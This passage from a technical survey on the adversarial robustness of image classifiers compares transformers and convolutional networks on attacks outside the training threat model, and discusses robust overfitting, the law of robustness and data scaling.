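Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier comparisons of the two architectures compared small convolutional networks with larger transformers that were trained differently and on different data. They trained DeiT-S (about 22 million parameters) and ResNet-50 (about 25 million) on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Clean accuracy was 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. Without adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001 was 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50, and both fell to zero at 4/255.

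They then trained both networks against a single-step attack with a budget of 4/255. GELU in the table is a smooth version of ReLU that transformers normally use as their activation function.

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

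With its standard ReLU activation, ResNet-50 was 9.1 points less robust than DeiT-S under AutoAttack. Changing the activation removed the difference. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, and Bai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this lack of smoothness weakens adversarial training.

The two networks still used different training recipes because neither trained well with the other's. With the ResNet's optimiser and light augmentation, DeiT-S reached only 31.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD, 8.4 points lower than with its own recipe. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, and became unstable with strong augmentation. Even DeiT-S initially collapsed to about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD, until Bai and colleagues gradually strengthened its augmentation over the first ten epochs.

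The near-exact tie therefore shows that a convolutional network can match a transformer of this size without attention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The tie is more convincing because Croce and Hein later managed to train a GELU ResNet-50 with AdamW, using a different recipe and a two-step attack, and it had the same 36.7% robust accuracy as Bai and colleagues' version on the same 1,000 images.

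Training also explained a large difference under patch attacks. Bai and colleagues used an attack that covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of one image into another, and ResNet-50 had not. With CutMix, ResNet-50 reached 49.1%.

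DeiT-S kept its advantage on natural distribution shifts, such as blurred photographs and images with altered textures, and Bai and colleagues attributed this to its attention-based architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes this and attributes part of the benefit to other design choices in transformers. Neither result involves adversarial attacks, but the question of which component is responsible also arises for robustness to attacks.

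### Attacks outside the training threat model

Croce and Hein took ImageNet networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and tested them against other kinds of attack. An ℓ2 attacker could make a change of Euclidean length 2. An ℓ1 attacker could make changes whose absolute values added up to 75, and an ℓ0 attacker could alter 100 pixels in any way. The last column is for an attacker who controls a frame two pixels wide around the image. The first three networks came from earlier work, while Croce and Hein trained the last three using the same pipeline.

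| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ (trained) | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Bai and colleagues) | 68.2% | 36.7% | 15.6% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 19.7% |
| DeiT-S (Bai and colleagues) | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 21.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |
| XCiT-S | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 22.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9% | 36.7% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 6.6% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9% | 44.0% | 34.3% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 20.8% |
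| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7% | 46.2% | 30.6% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 18.7% |

DeiT-S and Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 differ by 1.1 points on the ℓ∞ attack used in training. This is within sampling error, since each figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On the ℓ2 attack, which was not used in training, DeiT-S leads by 24.5 points, a difference that testing only the ℓ∞ attack would miss.

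The ℓ2 attack is hard to resist partly because the attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels. A 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so a change of length 2 spread evenly over them moves each by only about 1.3 brightness levels, well within the 4 levels the network trained against. The ResNets seem to be weak against concentrated changes, since they do even worse against ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks, which allow still more concentrated ones.

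ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network modelled on Swin but without attention. It is the most robust of the six networks to the ℓ∞ attack used in training, 9.5 points ahead of the retrained ResNet-50. Against ℓ2 changes, it is much better than the ResNet but 9.5 points behind DeiT-S. Under the 16 by 16 patch attack that Croce and Hein ran on the same networks, ConvNeXt-T had 21.9% accuracy and DeiT-S 21.4%. High ℓ∞ robustness therefore doesn't require attention, but a transformer's advantage on ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 attacks still needs explaining.

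### How much the patchified stem explains

To find the cause, Croce and Hein changed ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt-T a few components at a time. The stem, the network's first layer, mattered most. An ordinary ResNet starts with overlapping filters, whereas a patchified stem divides the image into squares that don't overlap, as a vision transformer does. They also tried depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, and widened the network to keep the parameter count similar. They gave each network 16 epochs of single-step adversarial training, starting from weights learned in ordinary training.

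| Network | ℓ∞ (trained) | ℓ2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| With GELU | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| With depth-wise convolutions | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| With a patchified stem | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| With a patchified stem and GELU | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| With all three | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | 29.5% |

The patchified stem alone more than doubled ℓ2 robustness and slightly lowered ℓ∞ robustness. None of these networks uses attention, so a large part of transformers' apparent advantage can come from how they divide the image into patches.

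A component's effect on robustness depends on the rest of the network and on the attack used to test it. Against the attack used in training, GELU alone raised robustness by 1.5 points and the patchified stem alone lowered it by 0.7, but together they raised it by 5.3. Layer Scale, a learned multiplier on the output of each block, raised ℓ∞ robustness by 1.4 points and lowered ℓ2 robustness by 7.2.

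Croce and Hein offer a tentative explanation. For any change *x* to *d* numbers,

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of a change can differ by a factor of up to √*d*, where *d* is the number of input values. This factor is about 388 for the whole image but only about 7 for a 4 by 4 colour patch. The proposed explanation is that if the first layer processes each patch separately, training against ℓ∞ changes should also give some protection against ℓ2 changes. However, an attacker can still put most of an ℓ2 change into a few patches, so the whole-image norms still matter, and the explanation is weaker evidence than the experiment.

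The stem still helped after longer training. The modified ResNet-50 in the earlier table, which has all three changes and was adversarially trained for 100 epochs, reached an ℓ2 accuracy of 34.3%, compared with 19.2% for the retrained ResNet-50. The same architecture had higher ℓ2 accuracy in the short run (38.2%) but lower ℓ∞ accuracy (35.0%, compared with 44.0% after longer training). Longer training may have fitted the network more closely to the attack used in training and made it less robust to others, though the two runs also used different recipes.

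DeiT-S is still ahead of the modified ResNet-50 by 5.8 points on ℓ2, 10.5 on ℓ1 and 10.0 on ℓ0. Attention might account for these differences, but so might DeiT-S's larger patches, its different training, or its lower accuracy on the attack used in training, if robustness to one attack reduces robustness to another. Because the components interact, attention could also contribute more than the remaining differences.

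### Twenty architectures on CIFAR-10

*Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compares twenty architectures trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using the same optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs. It tests each network with ℓ∞ changes within the same budget, ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5 and ℓ1 changes of up to 40. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack. The table shows ten of the twenty architectures.

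| Network | Attention? | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Yes | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet | Yes, with convolution | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| ViT | Yes | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | No | 31.8% | 29.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| PoolFormer | No | 38.9% | 28.8% | 34.3% | 27.4% |
| VGG | No | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
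| Swin | Yes, in local windows | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| WideResNet | No | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| ResNet | No | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| CvT | Yes, with convolution | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

The pattern resembles Croce and Hein's. ResNets do best on the attack used in training and poorly on the others, while several transformers do the reverse. Parameter count doesn't explain this, since ResNet and ViTAE, a transformer with convolutions, both have about 23 million parameters, but their worst-case accuracies are 14.3% and 28.1%.

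Liu and colleagues describe the ResNets as overfitting to the ℓ∞ attack. The networks generalised well to new images under that attack but failed against ℓ2 attacks, which is a different problem from robust overfitting.

The ranking also depends on the size of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. The ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is three times the one RobustBench uses in its CIFAR-10 ranking. With weaker ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, worst-case accuracy would depend more on the ℓ∞ attack, where ResNets lead. The order also reverses for natural corruptions such as fog and noise, where the adversarially trained ResNet had 79.2% accuracy and PVTv2 had 69.1%. So "robust generalisation" in this comparison means robustness to a particular set of attacks.

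Attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good worst-case result, since MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer did well without it and CvT, which uses it, came last of all twenty models. The effect of patch size is clearer. When Liu and colleagues reduced PVTv2's patches from 4 pixels wide to 1, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.2% to 46.6%, but its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack fell from 46.1% to 24.8%. PVTv2 then had almost the same profile as WideResNet, although it still used attention. Together with Croce and Hein's stem experiment, this result makes patches the best-supported explanation for much of the difference on unseen attacks.

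A more direct test of attention used CoAtNet, which has four stages. The first stage always used convolution, and each of the other three used either convolution or attention. The variants had between 16.0 and 17.4 million parameters.

| Stages with attention | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 35.6% | 27.6% |
| Second | 78.7% | 34.6% | 26.7% |
| Second and third | 77.8% | 37.9% | 30.0% |
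| Second, third and fourth | 74.3% | 37.3% | 30.3% |

Using attention in three stages of CoAtNet raised worst-case accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points. Using it in one stage did slightly worse than not using it at all. Even without attention, CoAtNet's worst-case accuracy was 13.3 points higher than the ResNet's, so most of its lead comes from something else in its design.

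Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2023) argue in *RBFormer* that adding convolution to a transformer makes it use more high-frequency information, and that this strengthens adversarial training. Shao and colleagues associated the same kind of information with less robustness in undefended networks. Both could be right, because adversarial training penalises reliance on fine details that an attacker can easily change, while ordinary training doesn't. But the theoretical argument in *RBFormer* wrongly treats the inverse Fourier transform as a steadily increasing function. The final design also changes how layers are stacked, so its overall gains don't show how much convolution contributes.

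### Does attention help by making weights sparse?

Liu and colleagues propose that attention makes a network's weights sparser, meaning that more of them are close to zero, and that sparse weights generalise better under attack. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions *F* can match random labels. For *n* training inputs *x_i* and labels σ_i that are +1 or −1 at random, it is

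$$R_S(F) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{f \in F} \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

A class that can match any random labelling has high complexity, and good training results then say little about new inputs.

The argument starts with a linear classifier that has weights θ, *d* inputs and labels *y* of +1 or −1. The worst ℓ∞ attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues described for linear units, gives

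$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,\theta^T(x+\delta) = y\,\theta^T x - \varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$$

The damage depends on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. If training keeps some norm ‖θ‖_p at or below Θ, the ℓ1 norm can still be as large as Θ*d*^(1−1/*p*). Liu and colleagues take from earlier work the bound

$$R_S(\hat F) \le R_S(F) + \varepsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}$$

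where F̂ is the class of functions under attack. With *p* = 2, the last term contains √*d*, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. With *p* = 1, this factor is 1. Limiting the ℓ1 norm therefore removes the penalty for high-dimensional inputs.

Penalising the ℓ1 norm during training tends to make some weights zero, but a sparse set of weights needn't have a small ℓ1 norm. For example, the sparse weights (10, 0, 0, 0) have an ℓ1 norm of 10, while the dense weights (1, 1, 1, 1) have a norm of 4.

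A bigger problem is that a small ℓ1 norm has a special benefit only against ℓ∞ attacks, where the convolutional networks did better, so the argument can't explain why transformers did better against the others. An ℓ2 attacker lowers the linear classifier's output by ε‖θ‖₂, so limiting the ℓ2 norm already avoids any factor of *d*. An ℓ1 attacker lowers it by ε times the largest single weight, which introduces no factor of *d* whether the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm is limited.

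To extend the argument to transformers, Liu and colleagues study a single block, *W*₁φ(*A*₁*x*), where *A*₁ stands for attention, φ for an activation function such as ReLU and *W*₁ for the feed-forward layer. Their theorem limits the ℓ1 norms linked to the two matrices to *b*₁ and *b*₂. For a margin γ, the part of the error bound that grows directly with these limits is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon b_1 b_2}{\gamma\sqrt n}$$

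The theorem treats *A*₁ as a fixed matrix. In a real transformer, attention depends on the image, so an attacker can change *A*₁ as well as *x*. The bound doesn't account for changes in *A*₁, which are what can make attention unusually sensitive. The theorem also assumes that *b*₁ is small instead of proving that attention makes it small, and any two-layer network with the same limits would get the same benefit.

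The evidence linking attention to sparsity comes from measurements. Liu and colleagues counted a weight as near zero if it was below 1% of the network's largest weight. On CIFAR-10, 65% of weights were near zero in ViT, 63% in PVTv2 and 41% in CoAtNet, compared with 15% in ResNet and 12% in VGG. Within CoAtNet, the query, key and value weights were the most concentrated near zero and the convolution weights the least. These results support an association between attention and sparsity, though a single unusually large weight can raise the share counted as near zero.

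Sparsity predicts robustness less well. VGG had a smaller share of near-zero weights than ResNet but was 11 points more robust in the worst case. On ImageNet, the shares for ViT and ResNet were nearly equal, at 95% and 92%, yet ViT was more robust, at 24.8% to ResNet's 20.1%. When Liu and colleagues made ResNet sparser with an ℓ1 penalty on its weights, worst-case accuracy rose by only about 2 points, while the best transformers were 15 to 19 points ahead. Sparsity may help a little, but it doesn't explain most of the difference.

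### The leading ImageNet networks in 2026

A transformer, MeanSparse Swin-L, leads RobustBench's ImageNet ranking, with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). MeanSparse, applied after adversarial training, removes small variations in the network's features. The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so stronger ones may exist outside it.

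*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four strong networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. All four were trained against three-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, the same budget used in the tests.

| Network | Attention? | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | No | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
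| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | No | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Yes, in local windows | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The fairest comparison is between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which are almost the same size and were both trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 images out of 1,000. ResNet-101 is much smaller and had a shorter, different training recipe, so the gap between it and the others is weak evidence about attention. Tests on undefended networks were a poor guide to how well both leading designs would do after adversarial training. In Shao and colleagues' test, the smaller versions, Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S, had only 7.9% and 15.9% accuracy, far behind ViT-S.

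Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust networks place the boundaries between categories where people do. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the four networks classified differently, and asked 60 people to pick between the two categories. Each network's choices matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be close to 50%, since any answer could match only one of the two networks, but neither the transformers nor the convolutional networks matched people's choices clearly more often. In a test without that constraint, the judgements of 17 other robust networks matched people's 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

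## Why can extra capacity make an adversarially trained network overfit?

The leading robust networks on ImageNet have almost 200 million parameters, and their size probably helps them form the complex decision boundaries that robustness requires. But a network that flexible can also form a separate boundary around each training image and the changes an attacker is allowed to make to it. It would then resist attacks on its training images without learning anything that protects new ones. The harm from extra capacity depends on how long training lasts, how much data there is and how often training repeats each image.

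### Wider networks and longer training

Rice and colleagues studied overfitting on CIFAR-10 by training wide residual networks, which are convolutional networks with a multiple of the usual number of channels. They trained for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped after the first cut, peaked soon after and then declined.

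The network had the same number of parameters at its peak as at the end, so capacity alone can't explain the decline. The learning rate also matters, probably because smaller updates let a network fit individual images more closely. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the decline began before the rate was cut at all. Smoother schedules led to the same kind of decline from a lower peak, so the suddenness of the cut isn't the cause.

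Rice and colleagues then varied the width. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, because a convolution has separate weights for every pair of input and output channels. The table shows robust test accuracy under PGD.

| Width factor | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 |

The wider network was more robust at both checkpoints and lost slightly less robustness between them. Across the whole range of widths, the best checkpoint improved as networks grew. The last checkpoint showed double descent, in which robust test error rose with width up to a factor of about 5 and then fell. Extra capacity can therefore make a network less robust below that width if training runs to the end. This might explain why Liu and JaJa found that tripling a network's width lowered its robust accuracy,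 although their training settings were different.

At every width, robust test accuracy peaked and then fell with more epochs. Training time and width therefore have different effects, even though both let a network fit its training data more closely. They can also interact. When Rice and colleagues trained two architectures with TRADES on two schedules each, only the smaller network on the shorter schedule showed no decline.

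Limiting capacity directly worked less well than stopping early. A ResNet-18 stopped early using validation images had 53.1% robust accuracy. The same architecture ended training at 47.0% with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. It ended at 51.2% with cutout, which blanks out a square in each training image, and at 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Weight penalties strong enough to close the gap between training and test accuracy did so by making the network less robust on both training and test images.

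### How much more data robust learning needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a wide residual network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set completely, even under attack. On test images it had about 87% clean accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy. They used a simple model of data to investigate whether this gap comes from a flaw in training or from a shortage of examples.

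In the model, each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* input values:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

Here θ is an unknown vector of length √*d*, *z* is random Gaussian noise and σ sets the size of the noise, which may grow as fast as *d*^(1/4). From *n* examples, a learner can estimate θ by averaging, and then classify a new *x* by the sign of *w*·*x*:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

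Without an attacker, a single example is enough to bring the error down to 1%. The individual entries of *w* are then very inaccurate, but their errors are random and mostly cancel in the dot product. The worst ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier prevents this cancellation and lowers the score by ε‖*w*‖₁. The typical score is about *d*, and while noise dominates *w*, each of its *d* entries has a size of about σ/√*n*. Leaving out constants, the classifier resists the attack if

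$$d > \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 \approx \varepsilon\,d\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n > \varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

At the highest noise level, σ² is proportional to √*d*, so the number of examples needed is proportional to ε²√*d*. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 input values, √*d* is about 55. The need for data can therefore grow with the size of the input, but this formula can't predict how many examples CIFAR-10 requires, because photographs are not Gaussian and the constants are unknown.

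Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, which a classifier could match by always predicting the same class. In this model, neither attention nor extra capacity can make up for having too few examples. A larger network can still fit its training examples, so its robust training accuracy rises even though its robust test accuracy can't rise much above one half.

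Architecture does matter for other kinds of data. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1, with some values flipped at random. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a linear classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 doesn't. Rounding removes the attack because it undoes any change smaller than 1. Adding such a step also greatly reduced the data needed for robust learning on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or white. An attention component could reduce the need for data in the same way if it removed an attacker's changes, but nobody has an equally simple rule for colour photographs.

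Data also affects robustness without adversarial training, though the evidence is weaker. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) trained ordinary classifiers on increasing amounts of data, eventually adding generated images. As the data grew, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack first fell, then rose to a high level. But the networks had become so confident that their gradients were vanishing, and Croce and Hein later showed that vanishing gradients can make PGD fail. Sun and colleagues argue that the robustness is real because they used no special defence, but very large logits can mask gradients without one. They also concluded that extra capacity brings no real robustness under ordinary training, so its benefits seem to depend on adversarial training.

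### The law of robustness

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, is the main theoretical argument for large networks. Suppose a network with *p* parameters fits *n* examples with *d* input values each, and the labels contain some noise. If it fits them more closely than the noise allows a perfect predictor to do, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least about

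$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The full bound also includes logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits the noise. Classical reasoning suggests that about *n* parameters are enough to fit *n* labels, but with *p* = *n* the Lipschitz constant must be at least about √*d*, or 55 for CIFAR-10. The network needs *nd* parameters for the bound to fall to about 1, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

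The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value almost everywhere. Such a function is therefore unlikely to match random labels of +1 and −1. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L*, the chance of matching all *n* labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). The chance that any of *N* such functions matches is at most *N* times that, so a match is unlikely unless log *N* is at least about *nd*/*L*². For a network with *p* parameters of bounded size, log *N* is roughly *p*, so *L* must be at least about √(*nd*/*p*).

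Bubeck and Sellke compared the result with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so they used an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of 784. That gives an *nd* of one to ten million, which is much closer to the parameter counts in the experiments than the tens of thousands expected from classical reasoning.

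For ImageNet, they estimate that good robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but they call this discussion highly speculative. The estimate assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite a measured effective dimension of about 40, and robust ImageNet networks usually train on the smaller version with 1.3 million images. With those two figures, *nd* is only about 52 million, less than the 86.6 million parameters of ViT-B/16. The estimate is too uncertain to show that today's networks are too small.

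The theorem limits how smooth a small network can be if it fits noisy labels. It doesn't imply that training will make a large network smooth, or that a smooth network will classify new images correctly. One of Bubeck and Sellke's own constructions makes this clear. It places a smooth bump *g* on each training example and multiplies it by that example's label:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n g(\|x-x_i\|)\,y_i, \qquad g(0)=1,\quad g(a)=0 \text{ for } a\ge 1$$

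If the training examples are random points on a high-dimensional sphere, they are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, so the bumps don't interfere and *f* fits every label. It is also smooth and uses only *n*(*d* + 1) parameters, close to the minimum in the theorem. But a new random point is almost certainly at least 1 away from every training example too, so *f* gives it a value of zero, whatever its label. So *f* has enough parameters and resists small changes to its training examples, but it has only memorised them.

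Bubeck and Sellke describe the relationship between fit, smoothness and robust test error as an open problem. Their theorem measures smoothness in the ℓ2 norm, while most of the experiments use ℓ∞ attacks. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network that stops training before it starts to fit the noise, so such a network might be smooth without being large. They see Rice and colleagues' success with early stopping as support for this.

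Later work has changed the scope of the result. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for more general data distributions, a number of parameters proportional to *n* may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension from squared error to a broad family of losses, including common classification losses. Fitting the training set can also be harmless, though *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) requires enough examples and a strong enough signal for this.

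### Scaling the network and the data together

If a shortage of images limits large networks, they should do better with more images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this with millions of artificial CIFAR-10 images from diffusion models and similar generators. They trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images, nearly always showing each image only once. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, which for perfectly realistic training images becomes

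$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. *B* and *E* are larger for less realistic images.

In this formula, a larger network never raises the loss for a given number of images, but it takes more computation to train, in proportion to *ND*. A fixed amount of computation therefore has a best network size, beyond which the network sees too few images. For good artificial images, one version of the analysis finds that the best network size *N* grows as the computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images *D* as the computation to the power 0.52. With a hundred times more computation, the best network should be about 9 times larger and train on about 11 times as many images.

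The previous record-holder on CIFAR-10 had 267 million parameters and 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% with a network of 79 million parameters. The gain is small, but it fits their wider finding that accuracy fell as networks became larger than the best size for that budget. By their formula, the smaller network could process more than three times as many images for the same computation. The comparison therefore changed the amount of training as well as the capacity, so it doesn't show that the larger network overfitted.

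When Bartoldson and colleagues increased the computation, a large network did best. Their most robust network had depth 94 and width factor 16, was trained on 500 million images, and reached 73.7% accuracy. More data let them benefit from extra capacity, as long as the images were realistic. With lower-quality images, the benefit of adding more images ran out sooner. They call this overfitting too, but presumably the network is learning the generator's errors, since it has little chance to memorise an image it is trained on only once.

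The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation researchers use. To understand why, Bartoldson and two colleagues' answers can't be assumed, so three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%. From their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original class. Three team members are a small and unrepresentative sample, but the result suggests that some of the remaining error comes from the attack changing what an image shows, which more capacity can't correct.

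Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still describe large amounts of diffusion-generated data as arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting. They also use the diffusion model's internal features as a training signal. The network must classify the attacked image and also produce features that a small added layer can match to those of the diffusion model. They report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in experiments that included convolutional networks and vision transformers. Bartoldson and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their formula only to convolutional networks, so the best sizes it predicts may not hold for models with attention.

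A wider survey found that size mattered more than data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with attacks that needed no access to the model, such as geometric masks and changes of style. Ten times more training data went with an attack success rate about 3 points lower, while ten times more parameters went with one about 13 points lower. But models with more parameters also tended to have more training data, so each figure includes some of the other's effect. Nearly all the models had only ordinary training, so the survey says little about robust overfitting. (For language models, Zimmerli and colleagues cite work in which larger size didn't consistently bring robustness.)

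### Too little data, memorised labels or sharp minima?

A shortage of data explains why robust accuracy is lower on test images than on training images, but not why robust test accuracy falls late in training, since the amount of data hasn't changed. It seems that the shortage makes overfitting possible, but the network overfits only later.

Repeated training on the same images helps to explain this. In Rice and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 run, the network processed each of 50,000 images 200 times, which makes 10 million presentations. Bartoldson and colleagues used about the same amount of training in their runs with 10 million images, but almost every image was new. A network gains little from memorising an image that isn't repeated. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10, the steady decline largely disappeared, although many of the machine-generated labels must have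 been wrong.

Another explanation is that the network memorises the labels of hard examples. In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues review work that makes this argument. The usual training label assigns a probability of 100% to one class. Suppose an image of a cat looks somewhat like a dog, and the attack increases the resemblance. Training still pushes the network towards complete certainty that the image shows a cat. The network can reach that certainty by memorising the image, but this bends the decision boundary, which may cause errors on other images.

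This explanation fits when the overfitting began. In Zhang and colleagues' run with a ResNet-18, the robust generalisation gap stayed close to zero for the first 100 epochs and grew only after the learning rate fell. By then the network had presumably learned what many images have in common, and small updates let it fit the exceptions. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid, which also makes it more plausible that attacks create misleading labels. Those were test images, but the study's preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can produce invalid images too.

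Without adding data, Zhang and colleagues then added a consistency loss, which penalises differences between the network's predictions for a clean image and for its attacked version. This softens the training target for an attacked image, which now depends partly on the network's prediction for the clean one. The robust generalisation gap became much smaller, so the number of images alone doesn't determine its size. The stronger version of the loss also raised robust test accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

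The network with width factor 20 lost slightly less robustness than the one with width factor 10, whereas it should have lost more if memorisation simply increased with capacity. Both may have been large enough to memorise nearly everything, in which case the wider one could have fitted the same exceptions with less damage elsewhere. This explanation would also be consistent with double descent, but Rice and colleagues' results don't test it directly.

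The third explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the final weights. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they don't. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues moved the weights in a random direction *u*, scaled to match the size of each filter, and attacked the training images again at every step:

$$L(t) = \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta \in S} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\,\theta + t\,u),\,y_i\big)$$

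Here ℓ is the loss on one example and *t* is the distance moved. The loss rose more steeply around the last checkpoint than around the best one. Earlier work the paper cites also found that flatter minima often have smaller robust generalisation gaps.

However, sharpness may be a result of overfitting. A network that fits many exceptions probably depends on a precise balance between its weights, so a random change to them would upset that balance. The consistency loss can't settle which causes which, because it changes the training targets as well as the shape of the minimum. A better test would flatten the minimum without changing the images or targets.

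Of the three explanations, memorisation is the best supported description of what happens late in training. Too little data encourages it, and sharp minima are probably a symptom of it. Extra capacity makes memorisation possible, but a large network trained on enough varied images is less likely to memorise them. Reducing capacity is an alternative, but it can lower peak robustness, as Yan's channel-suppressing module may have done in WRN-28-10.

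### How much capacity does attention add?

A model with attention may overfit because of its total size, and attention often accounts for less than half of its parameters. In a standard transformer block with tokens of *w* numbers, the query, key, value and output maps each have *w*² parameters. The feed-forward network expands each token to 4*w* numbers and then reduces it to *w* again, which takes 8*w*² parameters. The following counts are for *w* = 384, the width of DeiT-S, and leave out the small bias terms.

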